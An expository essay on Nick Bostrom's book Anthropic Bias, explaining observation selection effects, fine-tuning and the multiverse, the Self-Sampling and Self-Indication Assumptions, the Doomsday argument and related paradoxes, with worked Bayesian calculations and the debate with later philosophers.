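# Nick Bostrom's Anthropic Bias (2002): its arguments and its influence

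## The book and the problem it set out to solve

Nick Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias* (2002) is a philosophy book about how to reason from evidence that depends on someone existing to observe it. Bostrom proposes that in such cases each person should reason as if they were a random member of a class of observers. This rule bears on questions such as whether other universes exist and how long humanity is likely to last.

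The book began as a doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics. In a June 2000 mailing-list post, *PhD-thesis on Observational Selection Effects*, Bostrom announced that he had just submitted the thesis and planned to turn its 77,000 words into a book for a wider audience. Routledge published the book in a series of outstanding dissertations edited by the Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick.

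Bostrom leads up to his rule through cosmology in chapters 2 and 3, then argues for it with thought experiments and examples from science in chapters 4 and 5. He then examines the problems it raises. Chapters 6 and 7 cover the Doomsday argument, which concludes that humanity will probably die out sooner than we thought, and by chapter 9 the rule has led to even stranger paradoxes. In chapter 10 he revises it to apply to moments of an observer's life rather than to whole observers, and in chapter 11 he applies the new version to the earlier problems. In the preface he asks readers to withhold judgement until the final page, because he adds important qualifications piecemeal.

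### Selection effects

Bostrom uses an example from the astronomer Arthur Eddington. Suppose you catch a hundred fish in a pond, and every one is longer than six inches. Whether this shows that the pond holds no smaller fish depends on your net. If smaller fish slip through the mesh, you would have caught none of them whether or not the pond held any.

Bayes' theorem makes the point exact. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. Write P(H) for your credence in a hypothesis H before some piece of evidence E comes in (the prior), and P(H|E) for your credence in H given that evidence (the posterior). Then

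P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E)

Evidence E raises your credence in a hypothesis H if E was more probable given H than it was overall. Suppose E is a catch of a hundred fish, all large. H is the hypothesis that all the fish in the water are large, and the rival hypothesis is that half of them are small. If the net samples at random, the catch has a probability of 1 given H and (1/2)^100, which is practically zero, given the rival, so your credence in H rises. If the net can hold only large fish, the catch has a probability of 1 given either hypothesis, so your credences don't change.

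Sometimes the filter on our evidence is the need for an observer, and Bostrom calls the resulting bias an observation selection effect. His leading example is life on Earth. The fact that intelligent life evolved here doesn't show that it evolves easily on planets like ours, because any intelligent being will trace its origin to a planet where intelligent life evolved, however rare such planets are. Bostrom imagines asking all the aliens in the cosmos, by telepathy, whether life evolved on their planets too. They would all answer yes, but unless we knew how many had answered, we would learn nothing from it, because barren planets have no one to answer no.

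Our existence counts against a hypothesis on which life is so rare that the whole cosmos would probably be barren, but not against one on which life, though rare, is likely to arise somewhere.

"Life evolved on our planet" contains more information than "Life evolved on some planet" because it includes where we are. Philosophers call information about who, where or when you are indexical information, and much of the book concerns its value as evidence.

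### Fine-tuning and "this universe"

Physical theories contain twenty or so free parameters, numbers that physicists have to measure because the theories do not supply them. Some appear to lie within the very narrow range that permits life. In the classical big bang model, if the early universe had expanded slightly faster, galaxies would never have formed, and if it had expanded slightly more slowly, it would have collapsed almost at once. Some people explain this apparent fine-tuning by positing a designer. Others suppose that there are a great many universes, a multiverse, whose parameters vary at random. Most of those universes would be lifeless, but observers can exist only where life is possible, so they should expect to find themselves in a universe that permits it.

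The philosopher Ian Hacking objected in 1987 that one version of this reasoning commits what he called the inverse gambler's fallacy. A gambler walks into a room, sees someone roll a double six, and concludes that the dice have probably been rolling for some time. He is wrong, because the chance of a double six on this roll is 1 in 36 however many rolls came before it. Three authors replied independently in 1988 that Hacking's story lacks a selection effect. Suppose instead that the gambler has to wait outside until a double six comes up. He is then certain to see a double six when he enters, and the fact that he got in is some evidence of many rolls.

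Roger White and Phil Dowe pressed a version of the objection that is harder to answer. We know that this universe permits life, which is more specific than knowing that some universe does. Suppose each universe has a 1 in 10 chance of permitting life, and we start with equal credence in there being one universe and there being ten. The probability that some universe permits life is 0.1 if there is one universe and about 0.65 if there are ten, so learning only that some universe permits life raises our credence in ten universes from 50 to about 87 per cent. The probability that this universe permits life is 0.1 either way, because the other nine don't affect it, so learning that this one does leaves our credence at 50 per cent. Since we ought to use the most specific evidence we have, White concludes that fine-tuning gives us no reason to believe in a multiverse.

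Bostrom argues that facts about one universe can be evidence about others. In inflation theory, for instance, universes bubble out of a common background, so the properties of one carry information about the rest. Even if universes have no causal connection, he says, a rational person need not treat facts about one as uninformative about another. He also sees no reason why life in our universe should be weaker evidence for a multiverse than life in another. If "some universe permits life" favours a multiverse but "this universe permits life" does not, then learning that some other universe permits life would have to favour a multiverse more than learning only that some universe does.

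White has a reply to the argument from symmetry. In his calculation he assumes that this universe exists, but nobody assumes that any other does. If we learned that another universe permits life, we would also learn that it exists, which favours the hypothesis that there are many universes.

Bostrom's parable of the angel works better because it doesn't take the existence of this universe for granted. God has created either one universe or many, and an angel gives each possibility a credence of about one half. A messenger then reports that a certain universe, α, exists. The angel's conclusion should depend on how the messenger came to report on α. If he set out to learn whether α in particular exists, his report favours many universes, because α is more likely to exist if there are many. If he looked at whichever universe he came across, his report favours neither hypothesis.

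Bostrom compares our position to that of an angel whose messenger could report only on a universe with observers. If few universes have observers, receiving any report is evidence for many universes. Learning that the reported universe is α adds no further evidence. When more universes with observers exist, α is more likely to be among them but less likely to be the one the messenger picks, and these effects cancel. Suppose there are 1,000 possible universes with observers, all equally likely to exist. If ten of them exist, α has a 10 in 1,000 chance of being among them and then a 1 in 10 chance of being picked, or 1 in 1,000 overall. If a hundred exist, the chances are 100 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, which again gives 1 in 1,000. Fine-tuning therefore favours theories on which at least one universe with observers was likely to exist, but it gives no further support to theories on which there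 are more of them.

Chapter 11 repeats this more formally and adds a contrasting case. If observers could live under almost any value of some parameter, a multiverse would contain many observers who measure other values, and it would make our measuring this value no more likely than a single universe would. Our measurement supports the multiverse hypothesis only if life requires the parameter to fall within a narrow range.

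Other defenders of the multiverse had argued from how surprising fine-tuning is. Peter van Inwagen imagined someone who must draw the shortest of 1,048,576 straws or die, and who draws it. He thought that person should suspect that somebody rigged the draw. Bostrom shares the intuition but does not think it can support the argument. He considers Paul Horwich's analysis, on which an improbable event is surprising if it undermines the assumptions that made it improbable and if some alternative, not too far-fetched, would have made it very likely. To know whether fine-tuning meets these conditions, we would already need the probabilities that the appeal to surprise was supposed to give us. Neil Manson, who reviewed the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews in 2003, thought that Bostrom gave up on the appeal to surprise too early, since fine-tuning does count as surprising once a designer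 is among the alternatives.

### Anthropic principles and freak observers

Brandon Carter had given this kind of reasoning a name in 1974, when he coined the term "anthropic principle" for the idea that the conditions necessary for our presence as observers restrict what we can expect to observe. His weak version concerns our location within the universe. According to his strong version, the universe "must" allow observers to exist at some stage, and Bostrom complains that this can be read as either a truism or a piece of metaphysics. Later authors added to the confusion with versions of their own, and Bostrom counts more than thirty anthropic principles in the literature. In one of these, which Martin Gardner ridiculed, John Barrow and Frank Tipler propose that intelligent information-processing must come into existence and will then never die out.

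Bostrom keeps Carter's idea as the philosopher John Leslie restated it, that observers can find themselves only where observers are possible. He accepts that this is a tautology, since a tautology can help to explain something once we add facts about the world. But he objects that it excludes only places with no observers at all, and if the world is big enough, even a universe hostile to life will contain a few observers.

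His argument for this starts from black holes, which give off radiation at random as they evaporate. Any physical object, including a human brain in a particular state, has some minute chance of coming out of one. If the state of a brain fixes what its owner experiences, then every possible human experience has some chance of arising in this way. Bostrom took the cosmology of his day to favour an infinite universe, which would contain infinitely many black holes. Anything with a fixed chance of coming out of each black hole would then come out of one somewhere. The argument also works with random heat motion in a cloud of gas. Bostrom calls the brains that appear like this freak observers. He calls a world a Big World if it is so large, and has so much randomness in it, that for any observation a human could make, somebody somewhere almost certainly makes it.

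This problem affects even ordinary measurements, such as the temperature of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. One theory puts the temperature at about 2.7 kelvin, which is what astronomers observe, and a rival theory puts it at 3.1. Both theories describe a Big World. If the evidence is that someone observes 2.7, the first theory gives it a probability of practically 1. The rival theory does too, because somewhere in the world it describes, a black hole has emitted a brain that believes it has just read 2.7 off an instrument. By Bayes' theorem, evidence that two theories make equally probable cannot shift credence from one to the other, so the measurement doesn't help astronomers tell which theory is true.

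Bostrom's puzzle goes beyond the point, which he credits to Duhem and Quine, that one can always save a theory from contradiction by adjusting some other assumption. Here the evidence cannot even make one theory less probable than the other. The puzzle also differs from the worry that we might be dreaming, because a Big World gives us positive reason to think that all such illusions occur. The argument does not depend on what the theories are about, so it would apply to the rest of science as well as cosmology. Bostrom regards the conclusion as absurd and looks for the step that went wrong. He also presented the puzzle in a preprint, *Are Cosmological Theories Compatible with All Possible Evidence* (2002), and in the *Journal of Philosophy* as *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds* (2002).

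### The Self-Sampling Assumption

Bostrom traces the problem to how the evidence is described. "Someone observes 2.7" leaves out that *we* observe it. In a Big World, somebody is guaranteed to make that observation, but we are not.

We still need a probability for "we observe 2.7" on each theory, and neither theory mentions us. Bostrom gets one from the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), the principle that you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class. The reference class is the set of observers among whom you count yourself for this purpose. He postpones the hard question of who belongs in it and, for this example, includes every observer who ever exists. The probability that we make some observation, given a theory, is then the proportion of observers who would make it if the theory were true.

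Suppose, for illustration, that on either theory only one in a million of the observers who measure the background radiation gets a false reading, whether as a freak observer or through some other illusion. Then 999,999 in a million observe 2.7 if the 2.7 theory is true, and at most one in a million does if the 3.1 theory is true. If we began with equal credence in the two theories, we should be at least 99.9999 per cent confident in the first after observing 2.7. Astronomical observations can therefore count as evidence again, even though freak observers exist, because there are too few of them to matter.

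SSA is only a rule for assigning credences and does not require that anything really picked you at random. Bostrom contrasts it with a similar principle from the astrophysicist Richard Gott, whose wording might suggest a God who throws darts at a map to decide where each soul will be born. SSA also includes Carter's principles as special cases, since a random observer has no chance of being in a place without observers.

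Bostrom admits that his solution has a gap. The puzzle is strongest if the world is infinite, but an infinite world may contain infinitely many freak observers and infinitely many ordinary ones, in which case "the proportion of observers" has no clear meaning. He assumes a vast but finite number of observers. In a footnote in the last chapter, he suggests that a full treatment would have to use densities of observers in space, and he leaves that work to others.

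Bostrom then uses SSA against an argument from physics. In the 1890s Ludwig Boltzmann tried to explain why entropy, roughly the disorder of a physical system, increases with time. An orderly system will almost certainly become less orderly, so the puzzle is why the world around us is so orderly now. Boltzmann suggested that the universe as a whole is highly disordered, that regions of it occasionally become orderly by chance, and that we live in such a region because life could not exist anywhere else. Bostrom admires this as a use of observation selection effects nearly seventy years ahead of its time, but he thinks the explanation fails.

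The usual objection to Boltzmann's theory is that our orderly region is far larger than life needs. This counts against the theory under SSA, which has us reason as if we were random observers. A large region will typically hold more observers than a small one, but large regions are so much rarer that nearly all observers would live in small ones. The theory therefore makes it extremely improbable that we should see order on the scale we do. The philosopher Lawrence Sklar thought a defender could reasonably reply that some large regions would exist, so nothing we see contradicts the theory. Bostrom answers that the same reply would protect any theory of a big enough cosmos from any observation. He says that even a prior credence of 99.999999 per cent would not save Boltzmann's theory.

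SSA also supports drivers' suspicion that the next lane is moving faster. A lane is often slow because it has more cars in it, so a random driver is probably in a slow one. Bostrom criticizes a 1999 paper in *Nature* that had explained the suspicion as an illusion.

### Manson's objection and the later dispute

To rescue cosmology, Bostrom insists that when "we observe this" and "someone observes this" lead to different conclusions, we should base our beliefs on the more specific statement. Manson thinks this is hard to reconcile with chapter 2, because White had likewise asked us to reason from "this universe permits life" rather than "some universe does". If we must use the more specific evidence, and a multiverse does not make it more probable that this universe is fine-tuned, then fine-tuning is no evidence for a multiverse. On Manson's reading, Bostrom never denies the second premise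 and only considers it irrelevant.

But Bostrom does deny it. He ends his discussion of White by saying that "this universe permits life" itself raises the probability of a multiverse, and that by Bayes' theorem a multiverse must then raise the probability that this universe permits life. In the parable, too, he argues from everything the angel knows, including which universe the messenger named. Earlier in the same review, Manson himself praises Bostrom for exposing the flaws in the argument that a multiverse makes no difference to this universe. Still, the misreading is easy to understand. Bostrom says the support really comes from the greater chance that *some* universe has observers, and his notation is confusing, since E is the specific statement in chapter 2 and the vague one in chapter 5.

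Manson himself would modify or abandon the requirement to use the more specific evidence, and he offers a counterexample to it. A demographer reads that three named film stars died in a certain week, infers that three film stars died, and calculates a death rate. Manson claims that the death rate is independent of the deaths of those three in particular, so that requiring the demographer to use the more specific evidence would rule out a good inference.

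The probability that those three stars die depends on the death rate. If every star has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying in a given week, the chance that those three all die is one in a billion; if the risk is 1 in 10,000, it is one in a trillion. The named deaths therefore favour the higher rate. More exactly, with N stars and a weekly risk r, the probability that those three die and the others survive is r³(1 − r)^(N−3). The probability that exactly three die, whoever they are, is the same expression multiplied by the number of ways of choosing three stars out of N. That number does not depend on r, so it cancels in Bayes' theorem, and the demographer reaches the same result with or without the names. The example does not refute the demand for specific evidence.

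White's original challenge remains, and it depends on whether we may take this universe as given. The three film stars existed whatever the death rate. If our universe would also have existed whether it was alone or one of many, perhaps with other constants and no life, then White's arithmetic is right. If it is an open question which universes exist, as it is for the angel, then Bostrom's arithmetic is right. The parable assumes the second view without arguing for it.

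Philosophers still disagree about whether fine-tuning is evidence for a multiverse. In Philip Goff's *Why the Multiverse Can’t Explain Fine-Tuning* (2022), Jane learns that her IVF doctor rolled dice to decide whether to fertilise the egg, and got the five sixes required. Jane would not exist if the roll had failed, so there is a selection effect. Yet Goff holds that she would be foolish to infer that many doctors have been rolling dice, since their rolls would not make her own doctor's more likely to succeed. This is a good objection to the view that a selection effect is enough by itself to justify such an inference. It is weaker against Bostrom, because Jane's doctor would have been there to roll the dice with or without the other doctors, and the two sides disagree about whether a particular universe would likewise have existed with or without the others.

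Goff (2024), in *Is the fine-tuning evidence for a multiverse?*, repeated the charge, and a note in the manuscript of that paper extends it to arguments for a multiverse that draw on inflation, the theory Bostrom had cited against White. Kenny Boyce's *Fine-Tuning is Not Evidence for a Multiverse* (2025), an abstract for a physics conference in Miami, criticizes the reply from selection effects and the analogies its defenders use, such as the gambler waiting outside the room. Saad (2025), in *Planetary fine-tuning, cosmological fine-tuning, and the multiverse*, compares the universe to the Earth, which also seems to fall within a very narrow range of conditions hospitable to life. Astronomers can see that there are many other planets, however, whereas the existence of other universes is in dispute.

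## Does your existence favour a larger population? SSA, SIA and the Doomsday argument

Astronomers can use SSA to test theories of a Big World, but Bostrom also wants to show that it is reasonable in itself. He argues for this in chapter 4, *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*. The simplest thought experiment is Dungeon, a world of a hundred cells with one prisoner in each. Ninety cells are blue on the outside and ten are red. You are one of the prisoners, and you know these numbers but can't see the outside of your cell. Under SSA, you should be 90 per cent confident that it is blue, since 90 per cent of observers are in blue cells.

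If every prisoner bets on blue, 90 win, compared with about 50 if they all bet by flipping a coin. Bostrom admits that this isn't enough to justify the rule. A list telling each prisoner by name which colour to bet on could make all 100 win, though nobody in the dungeon could know which list to use.

He therefore turns to the odds they should accept. Suppose each prisoner is 50 per cent confident of being in a blue cell. Each will then sell a ticket that pays a dollar if the cell is blue for 50 cents, and a bookmaker can buy all hundred tickets for $50 and collect $90. If the prisoners are certain of blue, they will pay a dollar each for the tickets, and spend $100 to get $90 back. Ninety per cent is the only level of confidence at which no bookmaker can be sure of making money from the group. A selfish prisoner might not care about the group's losses, but Bostrom adds that anyone who went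 through the experiment many times could avoid losing on average only by using SSA's odds.

John Leslie's Emeralds case extends the rule to people who live at different times. Three people receive an emerald in one century, and five thousand others receive one several centuries later. If you have an emerald and don't know which century you are in, you should bet on the later one. The preprint *Antropocentric Bias* objects that the same reasoning works for balls: a ball from one of two groups probably came from the larger. That is true, and Bostrom says that a simple principle of indifference would give the right answer in Dungeon. SSA becomes controversial when the number of observers is in doubt.

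### Incubator

In Incubator, a machine in an otherwise empty world tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the machine creates one room with a black-bearded man in it. If it lands heads, the machine also creates a second room with a white-bearded man in it. You wake in a dark room knowing all this. Then the lights come on and you see that your beard is black. Bostrom compares three views of how confident you should be that the coin landed tails.

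| Model | Credence in tails in the dark | Credence in tails after seeing a black beard |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| SSA | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| SSA with SIA | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The naive model says that the coin is fair and that the colour of your beard is no evidence of how it landed. Bostrom shows that this is incoherent. A white beard would have proved that the coin landed heads, and if finding a white beard would raise your credence in heads, finding that it isn't white must lower it.

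SSA says how far. A black beard is certain given tails and has a probability of 1/2 given heads, so by Bayes' theorem

P(tails | black) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 2/3

Bostrom's prose swaps heads and tails partway through this derivation, but his formulas are right.

The third model adds the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), which tells you to treat your own existence as evidence that many observers exist. Heads produces twice as many observers as tails, so in the dark you should give heads a credence of 2/3 and tails 1/3. Seeing a black beard then brings you back to the odds of a fair coin:

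P(tails | black) = (1 × 1/3) / (1 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3) = 1/2

Bostrom adopts the second model for the time being and replaces it with a fourth in chapter 10.

Suppose that heads puts a rock in the second room instead of a man. Finding yourself in the first room is no longer evidence about the coin, since you could not have been the rock, so your credence in tails should stay at 1/2. Under SSA, the answer depends on whether the other occupant belongs in your reference class, even when you know that you are not that occupant. The physicist Ken Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, thinks this counts against SSA. If the other rooms would hold chimpanzees, you have to decide whether chimpanzees are intelligent enough to belong in your reference class before you can say how the coin probably fell.

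### The Doomsday argument

The Doomsday argument applies the second model to the human race. Brandon Carter thought of it first but did not publish it, and Leslie set it out in print in 1989. In chapter 6, *The Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom explains Leslie's version with two hypotheses about how many humans will ever live, 200 billion (H1) and 200 trillion (H2). Suppose that, from what you know of risks such as wars and asteroids, you give H1 a credence of 5 per cent and H2 95 per cent.

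Your birth rank, your place in the order in which all humans are born, is about 60 billion. By SSA, the probability of having any particular rank is one in 200 billion on H1 and one in 200 trillion on H2. The rank you actually have is therefore a thousand times more probable on H1:

P(H1 | rank) = (0.05 / 200 billion) / (0.05 / 200 billion + 0.95 / 200 trillion) ≈ 0.98

The argument has raised your credence in the smaller total from 5 to about 98 per cent. How worried you should be still depends on your prior. If you had given H1 a one-in-a-million chance, you would now give it only about one in a thousand. H1 also doesn't imply an immediate catastrophe, because humanity would take more than 900 years to reach 200 billion births if the population settled at 12 billion and people lived for 80 years. Leslie saw the argument as a reason to work harder at reducing the risks.

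Bostrom notes a difference between the Doomsday argument and Incubator. In Incubator, you can easily imagine not knowing the colour of your beard, and so work out what you should have believed before you saw it. It is much harder to describe someone who knows all that we know about the threats to humanity but has no idea how early in its history they live. Bostrom tries adding alien species, so that you don't know your rank among all observers, but you would still know your rank among humans. He leaves this problem unresolved and allows that sceptics may rely on it.

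The astrophysicist Richard Gott had published his own version in 1993. If you observe something at a random time in its existence, there is a 95 per cent chance that you are in the middle 95 per cent of it, in which case its future will last between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past. Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and it fell twenty years later, well within this range. Applied to births instead of years, with 60 billion humans born so far, the method predicts between 1.5 billion and 2.3 trillion more.

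Bostrom rejects this version because it has no place for prior probabilities. For example, a terrorist outside Stonehenge with a truck full of explosives should not estimate the monument's future from its age. The method also ignores that long-lasting things are more likely to still exist when you observe them. Gott later added a prior that treats every order of magnitude of duration as equally likely. Olum compared this prior with the running times of Broadway shows that opened between 1970 and 1990 and found that it fitted them badly. Gott's method underestimated how long newly opened shows would run.

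Many objections to Leslie's version are weaker than they look. In chapter 7, *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom answers Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver, who imagined a population that dies out after 1,000 members. If each member infers that the total will be at most twice their own rank, 501 are right and 499 are wrong, which seems little better than guessing. But Korb and Oliver chose the lowest limit that the argument supports at even odds, so about half of the members should be wrong. If the limit is three times each member's rank, 667 are right, and if it is thirty times, 967 are. The earliest members will always be wrong, as a Cro-Magnon would have been, but a good statistical method can mislead a minority.

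### Outsiders

Korb and Oliver also asked why the argument should not apply to a single life. If you have known about the argument for one minute, it seems to follow that you will probably die within a few more minutes. Bostrom replies that your prior probability of dying so soon is tiny, because you know roughly how long human lives last, and that the inference leaves out other people. He uses the term "outsiders" for members of the reference class whom a calculation ignores, and warns that SSA can give wrong answers when there are outsiders.

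Suppose you know there are a million small civilizations of 200 billion people each and a million large ones of 200 trillion each. You don't know which kind humanity is, but other evidence makes the odds 5 to 95 that it is small. Large civilizations contain a thousand times as many people, so a random person is a thousand times more likely to belong to any given large civilization than to any given small one. Learning that you are human therefore shifts the odds to 5 to 95,000. But you are also among the first 200 billion members of your species. That is certain if humanity is small and has a probability of one in a thousand if it is large, so the odds return to 5 to 95 and the Doomsday shift disappears.

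This works only if you know the proportion of small civilizations. If you only suspect that aliens exist, the argument gives you reason to think that more civilizations are small than you had supposed, and so that ours is probably small too. Olum finds it strange that our prospects should depend on distant aliens who cannot affect us. Bostrom answers that the aliens affect only what we should believe, just as evidence about one part of the world often bears on another. He adds that it would be no less odd if we could learn nothing about distant places from our surroundings.

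### How SIA cancels the argument

SIA gives the same result without any aliens. Write P(n) for your prior that n observers will ever exist, and suppose that n cannot exceed some finite limit. SIA multiplies this prior by n:

P(n | I exist) = α × n × P(n)

Here α is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. By SSA, the probability of having birth rank r is 1/n, provided that n is at least r. Bayes' theorem then gives

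P(n | rank r) ∝ (1/n) × α × n × P(n) = α × P(n)

The two factors of n cancel, so every total that is still possible keeps its original share of your credence. In Leslie's example, your existence shifts the odds from 5:95 to 5:95,000, and your birth rank shifts them back. The arithmetic is the same as in the case of the million civilizations, but there the small and large populations all exist, while here only one of the two possible human races ever will.

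Dennis Dieks first used something like SIA against the Doomsday argument in 1992, and Kopf, Krtous and Page showed in 1994 that it exactly cancels the argument's effect. Bartha and Hitchcock independently reached the same conclusion in *No One Knows the Date or the Hour* (1999). They agree with Leslie that our existing *now* favours an earlier end to humanity, but hold that our existing *at all* favours a later one.

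A case from the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz shows SIA at its most attractive. A device will destroy humanity if a certain digit of a physical constant is even, and secure its survival for millions of years if the digit is odd. Suppose that 100 billion people will have lived if the device destroys us and 100 trillion if it doesn't. Under SSA, we should be 99.9 per cent sure that the digit is even, merely because of when we live. With SIA added, our credence stays at 50 per cent.

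Bostrom treats SIA as an addition to SSA, but later writers usually use "SIA" to mean the two combined. Stuart Armstrong's *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) defines SIA as reasoning as if you were randomly selected from all the observers who, for all you know, might exist.

### The Presumptuous Philosopher

Bostrom's main objection to SIA concerns cases where we don't know our birth rank, so nothing cancels the extra probability SIA gives to large populations. He imagines physicists in 2100 who have narrowed the search for a theory of everything to two candidates, which they consider equally likely. On T1 the cosmos contains a trillion trillion observers (10^24), and on T2 it contains a trillion trillion trillion (10^36). They are about to run a simple experiment to decide between the theories when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because SIA already makes T2 a trillion times more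 likely. Bostrom thinks this is absurd and that SIA is therefore false.

Knowing our birth rank among humans doesn't help, because we don't know how many aliens came before us. Monton (2002) argued in *The Doomsday Argument Without Knowledge of Birth Rank* that the Doomsday argument works even if we don't know our birth rank, which would weaken Bostrom's objection. Bradley (2005) defended Bostrom against Monton in *No doomsday argument without knowledge of birth rank*.

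If one theory says that the universe contains infinitely many observers and another says finitely many, SIA gives the first a probability of 1 as long as its prior is above zero. Bostrom objects that nobody can determine the size of the universe just by noticing that they exist.

Bostrom thinks SIA goes wrong by treating you as a sample from all possible observers. That would be right if someone had picked you at random from them and then checked whether you existed. But only actual observers reason about themselves, so he concludes that you should see yourself as a sample from them alone. In the parable of the angel, a messenger could have reported that the observer he was looking for did not exist, whereas you could never learn that about yourself.

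This last point is not enough to support Bostrom's view. He accepts that our existence is evidence against theories on which there would probably be no observers, even though we could never have learned that there were none. So our inability to observe the alternative cannot by itself stop our existence from being evidence. Olum illustrates the problem with a coin toss in which tails creates ten billion people and heads creates some smaller number, N. On Bostrom's view, your credence in heads before you learn anything more is 1/2 whether N is a billion or one, but zero if N is zero. With SIA, it falls smoothly towards zero as N shrinks.

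### SIA's defenders

Olum also tries to show that existing is like being chosen. Suppose you belong to a large pool of volunteers, and an experimenter tosses a coin. She puts ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails. If she chooses them at random, finding yourself in a room makes you 99 per cent confident of tails, and learning that your room is one of the first ten returns you to 50 per cent. If she had guaranteed you a place, finding yourself in a room would leave you at 50 per cent, and learning that it is one of the first ten would make you 99 per cent confident of heads.

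Olum thinks that existing is like being chosen at random, because everyone in a room can then reason in the same way. If you were guaranteed a place, you would have a special status that, among a thousand people chosen, at most nine others could share. This is a good challenge to SSA, since it is hard to see why the universe had to include you. But the volunteers already existed when the experimenter chose among them, and merely possible people do not exist. Someone who doubts that possible people belong in the calculation will find a pool of them as questionable as SIA.

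Olum accepts that the presumptuous philosopher is right if the two theories are equally likely beforehand, but suggests that they may not be. If a stranger offers you ten dollars tomorrow for one today, you will probably refuse, and you will still refuse if he offers ten million. You must therefore think his promise is less likely to be kept the more money he offers. Olum suggests that perhaps we should likewise consider a theory less likely beforehand the bigger the universe it describes.

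In *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, Bostrom and Ćirković reply that scientists prefer simple theories, not small universes, and that cosmologists readily posit enormous ones. They also change the example so that a penalty for size would make no difference. The two new theories agree about the size of the universe, but one predicts a trillion times more observers. The philosopher bets on that theory, and then an experiment with a one-in-a-million chance of error favours its rival. He still thinks the rival has only about a one-in-a-million chance of being true, so he makes the same bet again. This reply defeats Olum's proposal to penalise size, though he could still accept that the philosopher is right to bet this way.

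Dieks denies that he needs SIA. *Reasoning About the Future* (Dieks 2005) argues that our ordinary estimates of the risk of extinction already take account of when we live. If we forgot the date, we would have to change them drastically, and learning it again would change them back. The annotated *Anthropic Preprint Archive* on the book's website calls him a "closet supporter of SIA". The label fits his probabilities, since someone who ends with the ordinary estimates must have favoured larger populations before learning the date. But Dieks offers a different reason for those probabilities, and the Presumptuous Philosopher case does not obviously apply to an argument about forecasts made at a known date.

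The statistician Radford Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, uses no sampling assumption. He compares theories by how probable each makes the existence of someone with exactly your memories. Suppose each observer has a one in 10^50 chance of having them. The probability that someone has them is then about 10^-26 if there are 10^24 observers and 10^-14 if there are 10^36. This again favours the larger population by a trillion to one, so Neal's method usually agrees with SIA.

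*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) adds a sampling step to Neal's method to remove this preference for large populations. Before you consult your memories, you treat them as one of the sets of memories that the universe actually contains. In the example above, the chance that a random observer has your memories is one in 10^50 whatever the population, so the presumptuous philosopher's argument fails. This is a better defence of sampling than Bostrom's remark that only actual observers reason, because it specifies what you are supposed to be uncertain about. But sampling also seems to bring back the Doomsday argument, because most memories in a long human history would be of later centuries, which makes memories of an early century less probable.

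### Objections to both assumptions

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *SIA > SSA, part 4*, defends the presumptuous philosopher. He argues that accepting this one strange result gives us a simple theory, while rejecting it leads to endless complications, and that SSA is just as presumptuous. *SIA Is Just Being a Bayesian About the Fact That One Exists* gives the example of archaeologists finding overwhelming evidence that Neanderthals vastly outnumbered us. If Neanderthals belong in your reference class, SSA tells you to doubt the archaeologists, because a random member of the class would then almost certainly have been a Neanderthal. With a thousand Neanderthals for every human, your being human would count against the finding by a factor of about a thousand. SIA cancels this factor exactly by giving more weight to the larger total population.

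A defender of SSA can leave Neanderthals out of the reference class, and Bostrom lists them as a borderline case. But then whether to believe the archaeologists depends on the choice of class. SIA has the advantage here, though it has awkward results of its own. Leslie considers a theory on which planets form only in a narrow ring of the galaxy, and imagines astronomers discovering that the Sun lies in that ring. Under SIA, the theory starts out much less probable than a rival on which planets are everywhere, because it predicts so few observers. Olum accepts that the discovery, which looks like strong evidence for the theory, only makes the two equally probable. SIA also doesn't avoid every gloomy forecast, since the forum post *SIA doomsday* derives a different doomsday argument from it.

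Infinite worlds leave SSA's proportions undefined, and they are a problem for SIA too. SIA compares how many people with experiences like yours each theory predicts. *Anthropic reasoning in infinite worlds* points out that this comparison has no clear answer if two theories both predict infinitely many. The difficulty is more pressing for SIA because it makes us certain that we live in an infinite world if we give that possibility any credence at all. Carlsmith counts this difficulty among SIA's most serious faults.

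## Observer-moments, the Observation Equation and Sleeping Beauty

Without SIA to cancel it, the Doomsday shift also applies to cases where it is much harder to accept, and Bostrom collects examples in chapter 9. In one, Adam and Eve, the first two humans, know that if Eve has a child they will have billions of descendants. A serpent tells them not to worry about pregnancy. It argues that if Eve conceives, they will be the first two of billions of people, which is extremely improbable for a random observer. If she doesn't, they are the only people who will ever live, and their early birth ranks are certain. Even if the chance of pregnancy would ordinarily be about a half, under SSA it falls below one in a billion.

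In Lazy Adam, the couple have a foolproof way of conceiving, and they resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave that morning. Suppose the chance of such a deer is 1 in 10,000 and a child would lead to two billion people. Then

P(deer | among the first two) = 0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.9999 × 10^-9) ≈ 0.99999

Adam can stay in bed and wait for his dinner to arrive. To repeat this on ten mornings, he would have to plan for about 10^40 descendants.

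Quantum Joe is alone in the cosmos. He builds a quantum device that outputs a digit from 0 to 9, each with a 10 per cent chance, and connects it to a machine that will make 10,000 clones of him unless the digit is 0. Under SSA,

P(zero | first) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9/10,001) ≈ 0.999

Adam seems to have psychic power over deer, and Joe seems to know better than quantum physics.

Bostrom argues that Adam has no such power. Adam has good reason to expect a deer, but if he had tried this, almost certainly none would have come. To work out what would have happened, we imagine a world with the same laws as ours and the same history up to that morning, and in that world Adam's intentions have no effect on deer. Adam can't reach this conclusion because it depends on knowing that many people were born after him. If he knew that too, he would know that no deer was coming. Without that knowledge, he would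 be mistaken in expecting one, like the ten prisoners in Dungeon who bet that their cells are blue when they are red.

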